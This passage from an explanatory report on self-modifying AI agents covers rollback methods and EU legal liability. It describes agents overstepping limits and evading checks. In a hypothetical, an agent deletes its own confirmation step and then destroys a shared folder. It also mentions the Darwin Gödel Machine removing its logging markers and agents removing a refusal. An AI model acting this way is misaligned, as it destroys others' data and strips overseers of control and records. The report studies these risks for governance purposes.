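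*From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a repair method that uses such links. It starts from a faulty memory, traces the claims, plans and actions that may depend on it, and checks whether any have independent support. It then reruns the affected steps that matter to the answer. In the calendar example, the method would start from the false note and trace any later Tuesday lunches that came from it, but could leave a lunch unchanged if Ana had separately confirmed the day.

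Snapshots require less investigation. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a model write changes to a simulated harness, along with a program to undo each one. Of the 478 changes that achieved their purpose, 197 (41%) had undo programs that failed to restore the earlier state when tested under varied conditions. Undoing even a simple change requires information about the earlier state. If a change sets a time limit to 60 seconds, the undo program needs a record that the limit was previously 30 seconds, or that there was none.

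In a separate comparison, restoring saved copies of the affected parts worked more often than running the researchers' own undo programs. When later changes had touched other parts of the harness, the copies worked in all 300 cases and the programs in 243. When later changes had touched the same part, the copies worked in 159 cases and the programs in 131. An operator is therefore much more likely to undo a change cleanly before later changes build on it.

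### What a complete rollback covers

The calendar assistant's operator would need to restore more than the self-description and the source code.

| Part | What to restore | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | The earlier commit and its software packages | The running process keeps the newer code until it restarts |
| Settings | Tools, permissions, approval rules and schedules | Standing approvals granted since the snapshot |
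| Memory | Notes and self-description files | Summaries, search indexes and conversation archives |
| Skills | The earlier library, including scripts | Skills the agent wrote with a bad skill in its context |
| Model version | The earlier checkpoint or provider version | The provider may have withdrawn that version |
| Databases | Data in a format the earlier code can read | Records that people have added since |

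*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) adds cached plans and files shared with other agents to a similar list.

The restored parts also have to come from the same moment. NanoClaw's updater pairs old code with a snapshot of its data, but returning Ouroboros to an earlier commit doesn't by itself restore its separate memory folder. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's checkpoints cover only part of the local state and none of the state held by outside services.

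Their own system, Planarian, saves files and running processes together. In tests of system and database administration, it increased completion times by 1% to 3%. After a rollback, it also tells the agent what state has been restored and what happened during the abandoned attempt. Otherwise, the agent's conversation history could describe changes that no longer exist.

The operator should stop the agent before restoring anything, since it might write new files during the restore. The snapshots and the code that restores them should be out of the agent's reach, as an emergency stop should be.

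A complete rollback can also destroy legitimate work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) reports file experiments in which restoring a whole saved file erased edits that someone else had made after the agent's. A three-way merge preserved those edits when they were in a separate paragraph, but left overlapping edits unresolved.

Restoring old data can bring back something a user asked the agent to forget. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) found that one version of the memory system Mem0 writes the text of deleted memories into a history table. Backups also keep deleted text, which is useful for undoing mistakes but bad for privacy. After a rollback, the operator needs to reapply any deletions, security fixes and permission withdrawals made since the snapshot.

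### What a rollback can't recall

According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if there is a full record of it, the person or agent restoring it already has the authority to write it back, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state. The calendar assistant's invitations don't meet the last condition. The assistant can send cancellations, but a guest may already have turned down another appointment.

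A cancellation is a compensating action, which offsets an earlier action without erasing it. Guo and colleagues use such actions for outside services. For example, before their system changes a database row, it saves the old values so it can restore them later. This works only if the service offers a suitable operation, and no operation can undo the fact that someone has read a message.

Many tools may have effects that are hard to undo. Waghmare and Sufi put 115 of 536 tools in their least recoverable class. But these labels are drafts, and when one of the researchers reviewed a sample with help from an AI system, only 75 of 148 ratings matched.

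The operator also can't reach copies held elsewhere, such as those of a published rescheduling skill that other agents have installed. Another agent may have saved the false note about Ana in its own memory. The operator can warn the other users if there is a record of who received what.

The restored agent may also repeat what the rollback was meant to undo. If its memory predates the invitations, it may send them again, so the rollback should not erase the log of outside actions. It may relearn the same habit if the original cause remains. In Tallam's experiment, users who wanted fast answers could have taught the agent to be brisk again after someone cleared its memory.

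*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, concludes that rollback is the least developed capability. The experiments by Tallam, Shang and Sah each test part of the problem, but none restores an agent whose memory, skills and code have all changed during months of real use.

Checking a rollback requires testing how the agent acts as well as asking what its instructions are. Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Identity Is More Than Recall*, tested agents whose files named a "direct parent", the identity each agent descended from. The agents gave the right name in all 48 direct answers but mentioned it in only one of 48 open descriptions of themselves, so an agent can recall a fact without using it. Their benchmark tests decisions as well as recall, including after someone restores an earlier identity. A simple test for the calendar assistant is to give it an unclear request,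 with outgoing invitations disabled, and see whether it asks a question.

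## Legal responsibility for an agent that changes itself

Regulators usually approve a particular version of a product, and courts hearing liability claims usually ask whether the product was defective when the manufacturer released it. A self-modifying agent soon differs from the version that was approved or released. Hope made almost seven commits a day to its own program, so a month-long assessment would be about 200 commits out of date by the time it was finished.

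European law does anticipate products that change after sale, but it mostly assumes that a person or a company makes the change.

### When a change makes a new system

The EU AI Act's detailed rules on this mainly concern high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants or act as safety components in medical devices. In its answers to common questions, the European Commission says that the existing rules cover AI agents and that a system's evolution has, in principle, no legal implications unless the system is high-risk. The calendar assistant can therefore patch its time-zone code without a new assessment, but an agent that ranks job applicants for a retailer is high-risk, so changes to it can have legal implications.

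The provider of such an agent, usually the company that develops it and releases it under its own name, must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, oversight and record-keeping. *Article 3*, in the European Commission's online copy of the Act, defines a later change as a "substantial modification" if the provider didn't foresee or plan it in that assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the purpose the provider assessed.

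Recital 128 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, treats a system as new and in need of its own assessment after any change that "may affect" compliance, such as a change of software architecture. The Act's definition of substantial modification requires an actual effect. The difference matters for an agent that rewrites its code every day, because almost any patch may affect accuracy but few will. Recitals guide the reading of a law without overriding it, so the definition's narrower wording should prevail.

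Neither passage ranks changes by level. The table applies the definition to the retailer's agent, with invented examples on which a regulator might disagree.

| Level | Probably not substantial | Probably substantial, if unforeseen |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | "Interviews are on Thursdays" | Notes on past hires that lower older applicants' scores |
| Skill | Steps for reading a new CV format | A procedure for ranking current staff for promotion |
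| Configuration | The language of the reports | A lower shortlist cut-off that makes the results less accurate for one group |
| Source code | A faster file reader | Removing the step where a person confirms rejections |
| Model | Retraining within limits set in advance | An unassessed model with different error rates |

The promotion example comes from *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), an analysis for the think tank CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are CERRE members, supported or contributed to the series. Schnurr also discusses a personnel department that changes the scoring weights and cut-off through the vendor's settings page. This may change the system's risks even though nobody has touched the code or the training data, and he considers the legal result unclear.

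A change to one system can also affect another. In Schnurr's hospital example, one system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. If the vendor of the first system recalibrates it as planned, the alarms may become less reliable, although nobody has changed the alarm system or substantially modified either system. The same could happen to an agent whose skills depend on another agent's output.

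### Changes foreseen at the first assessment

The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current user continues to use the system. For systems that continue to learn after release, changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation.

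An agent that saves memories and skills seems to fit this exception, since the recital describes learning as automatically adapting how the system carries out its functions. That description could also cover an agent that edits its own code. But a provider can hardly determine in advance how an arbitrary rewrite will perform, so a line in the documentation such as "the agent may improve its program" probably wouldn't be enough to qualify for the exception.

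Providers have a reason to define the permitted changes broadly, because doing so can spare them later assessments. For hiring systems and most other listed high-risk uses, the provider carries out the assessment itself, with no outside body involved, so the same company can set the limits and judge whether a change stays within them.

Small changes can also add up. Suppose the provider allows any update that lowers accuracy for a group of applicants by less than 1 percentage point. Ten updates that each lower it by 0.8 points all pass, but together they lower it by 8 points. The provider could catch this drop by comparing each version with the assessed one instead of with its predecessor. Schnurr suggests that regulators could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he notes the extra burden. This check seems more useful for self-modifying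 agents than for ordinary software, because the agents can make many more small changes.

When he wrote in June 2026, the Commission had not yet issued its guidance on substantial modification.

### Who becomes the provider

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, the retailer takes over the provider's duties if it substantially modifies the hiring agent, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk. The original company then stops being the provider of that system. It must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that users must not turn its system into a high-risk one.

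These rules refer to a "deployer or other third-party" that makes the change. An agent isn't a legal person, so somebody else has to count as the modifier, and the Act doesn't settle who. The retailer is the obvious candidate if it switched on self-modification. But if the original company made self-modification the default, as OpenClaw's developers did with automatic skill-learning, that company arguably made the choice.

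An agent might also start doing high-risk work without anyone deciding that it should. Suppose an employee asks a general office assistant to "deal with the applications in the inbox", and the assistant writes itself a skill for ranking candidates. Schnurr considers the rule on changed purposes poorly suited to such cases, because the new purpose comes from the agent's own behaviour. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose. That would help classify the assistant but wouldn't by itself identify the provider.

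### Records, oversight and feedback loops

*Article 12* of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs throughout their lifetime, including records of events that help identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. For a self-modifying agent, this probably means recording every accepted change, including those to memory and settings. An edit to the logging code, like the one that removed the Darwin Gödel Machine's markers, might itself be a substantial modification because it affects compliance with the logging duty.

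*Article 14* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) also requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use. The earlier findings on approval prompts suggest that an "Approve" button wouldn't be enough.

Article 15 covers feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Providers of systems that continue to learn must eliminate this risk or reduce it as far as possible. The hiring agent could create such a loop by saving the note "Applicants from this university do well" when those applicants did well only in its own rankings.

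An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI changed the dates for these duties. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Systems on the market before the relevant date have a grace period, but the provider must comply fully if their design changes significantly after that date. An agent released in early 2027 could therefore end its own grace period by rewriting itself in 2028, perhaps without its original developer knowing.

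### Changes to the model and changes to the harness

The AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. The law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models* that a company modifying someone else's model becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its duties then cover only the modification.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 use the computation used for a modification as an indicator, with a threshold of one third of the computation used to train the original model. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the modification would need more than 10²⁴, which is far more than most users will ever use.

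A new harness doesn't alter the model, so it shouldn't make anyone a model provider, however much it improves the agent. It can still matter under the rules for high-risk systems, since Schnurr lists new tools, revised prompts and agent scaffolding among the changes that may affect compliance.

Computing power is also a poor indicator of whether some changes are significant. Fan and colleagues' model edited weights directly and Irregular's agents removed a refusal, and both changes probably took far less than a third of the original computation. The one-third threshold is only indicative, so a regulator could still find such a change significant, but someone would have to notice it first.

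### Approving a range of changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves some changes to medical devices before they are made. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan with its application for the device. The plan contains a description of the intended changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the protocol and the device keeps its intended use.

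For example, a company might plan to retrain its tumour-detection program each time it collects scans from five more hospitals. The protocol could require the new version to find at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans and to do no worse than the authorised version for any age group. If the new version fails either requirement, the company keeps the old one.

Settings would fit such a plan well, because the provider could list the permitted values and test them beforehand. For skills, the provider could limit the tools they use and include in the protocol a comparison of the agent with and without each new skill.

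Memory is harder to cover in a plan, even though it seems the shallowest level of self-modification. A plan can limit what kind of note an agent saves, but individually harmless notes can together weaken the agent's refusals. The protocol would therefore also have to include repeated tests of the agent's behaviour.

Open-ended changes to source code don't fit, because nobody can describe or assess them beforehand. A narrow class of code changes might. For instance, the provider could let the hiring agent repair its file reader if the repair passes fixed tests and changes no other file. Retraining is among the deepest changes in the usual ranking, yet it is one of the main uses of the FDA's plans. Whether a change fits depends on whether someone can specify it and test its effects, and its level is only a rough guide to that.

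Under the FDA's approach, an independent reviewer also checks the plan. The EU's exception for foreseen changes often involves no such reviewer, so copying the plan's three parts into a provider's own documentation would give weaker protection.

### Product liability and cyber-resilience

The AI Act imposes duties on companies but doesn't provide compensation for people's losses. The new EU Product Liability Directive does, and it is due to apply to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. Each member state has to write it into national law. An injured person only has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, not that the manufacturer was careless.

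The directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. A manufacturer that still controls updates can be liable for a defect that an update introduces, or for failing to supply a necessary security update. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider how any ability to keep learning or acquire new features affects the product. According to a recital, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes.

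Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service can become liable as a manufacturer. They can escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part the modification didn't affect.

Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers make and supply it outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a product it sells can be liable for a defect in the software, but the developers are not.

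The Cyber Resilience Act sets security requirements for software and connected devices on the EU market, most of which apply from December 2027. Its definition of substantial modification closely resembles the AI Act's. According to Schnurr, draft Commission guidance considers whether an update introduces new ways to attack the product, or changes the likelihood or impact of known risks. An agent's patch that opens a new network connection might well count as a substantial modification, while a small security fix usually wouldn't.

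Under this Act, a person who substantially modifies a product and then makes it available on the market takes on the manufacturer's duties for the affected part, or for the whole product if the change affects the security of the product as a whole. This rule shouldn't apply to a user who keeps a fork on her own computer, because she doesn't supply it to anyone, but it could apply to a company that sells the same fork.

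### Frontier-AI laws and safety frameworks

US state laws on frontier AI mainly cover the largest models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The developer must publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act also uses training computation to determine which models it covers.

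A user's patch to a harness doesn't meet either test. The California law does apply to some harness issues inside large AI companies, because their published frameworks must address catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model evades oversight. A company that let a frontier model rewrite its own monitoring code would find it hard to leave that risk out of its framework.

Developers' voluntary frameworks can be broader. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers agentic systems that substantially advance what AI can do, including significant internal ones, and major changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. It therefore covers some harness changes, but only in OpenAI's own deployments, not in a customer's fork.

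In its January 2026 request for comments on agent security, the US standards institute NIST described an agent as at least one model together with scaffolding software that gives it tools. That description includes the harness as well as the model, but a request for comments doesn't impose duties on anyone.

### A fork that deletes the wrong folder

Suppose Inês, a freelance translator in Lisbon, runs her own fork of an open-source agent with a rented model. The agent's file tool asks for confirmation before it deletes anything. To work faster, the agent removes the confirmation step from its code, passes its tests and restarts. A week later it deletes a shared folder to free up space. The folder held the only copies of a friend's family photos, along with documents that a client needed to win a €30,000 contract.

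The AI Act's high-risk rules don't apply, because tidying files isn't a high-risk use. The product liability directive covers the destruction of private data, so the friend may have a claim if she can find a liable manufacturer. It doesn't cover a company's lost profit, so the client would have to rely on its contract with Inês or on national negligence law.

Inês chose the agent, let it edit its own code and gave it access to other people's files. She was also the only person who could have reviewed the patch. If she promised the client to keep the documents safe, she can't easily excuse a breach of that promise by blaming her software. Her defence to a negligence claim is that she didn't write the patch and may not have known about it. That defence is weaker if the agent notified her, or if the documentation warned her to review such changes.

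It is less certain that she is a manufacturer, because the agent rewrote the code and the directive doesn't state whether a person who runs an agent that rewrites itself has "modified" it. To count as a manufacturer, she must also have put the modified product into service commercially. A freelancer's use might qualify, but purely private use should not.

The upstream project's developers designed an agent that could remove its own confirmation prompt, though they could have put the prompt in a protected part. If they are volunteers who give the software away, the directive exempts them. If a company supplies it commercially, the dispute is over whether the company controlled the change. The company can argue that the defect arose later, in somebody else's fork, and the friend can answer that the company consented to such changes in advance by designing the agent to patch itself. The directive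 treats modifications that a manufacturer authorises as within its control, but it is unsettled whether building in self-modification counts as authorisation. The friend's argument weakens as the fork diverges from upstream.

The model provider supplied the model that proposed the patch and later chose the folder. A model can be a component of a larger product, and the maker of a defective component can be liable. But the friend would have to show that the model was defective, and a model that writes working code on request may be doing what its provider promised. Inês's harness also controlled which code the model could change. The case against the provider would be stronger if it had advertised the model as safe for unsupervised file management.

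*A commercial host.* Suppose Inês rents the agent from a company that runs the fork under its own brand. The company supplies the product, profits from it, and can control updates, permissions and backups. It could have blocked the edit for every customer at once. It is the easiest of the four to hold liable, although it may argue that Inês enabled self-modification against its advice. A company that only rents out an empty server has much less control and a much better defence.

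The new directive has not yet taken effect, so no court has applied it to such a case. More than one of the four could be liable for the photos, and under the directive an injured person can claim the full amount from any of those liable, who can then divide the cost among themselves.

The friend may struggle to prove what happened, because the agent may have changed several times since it deleted her photos. The directive lets a court order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence once the claim is plausible, and the court must presume the product defective if the defendant fails to comply. The defendant can try to rebut that presumption, but this will be difficult without a record of what the agent changed and when.
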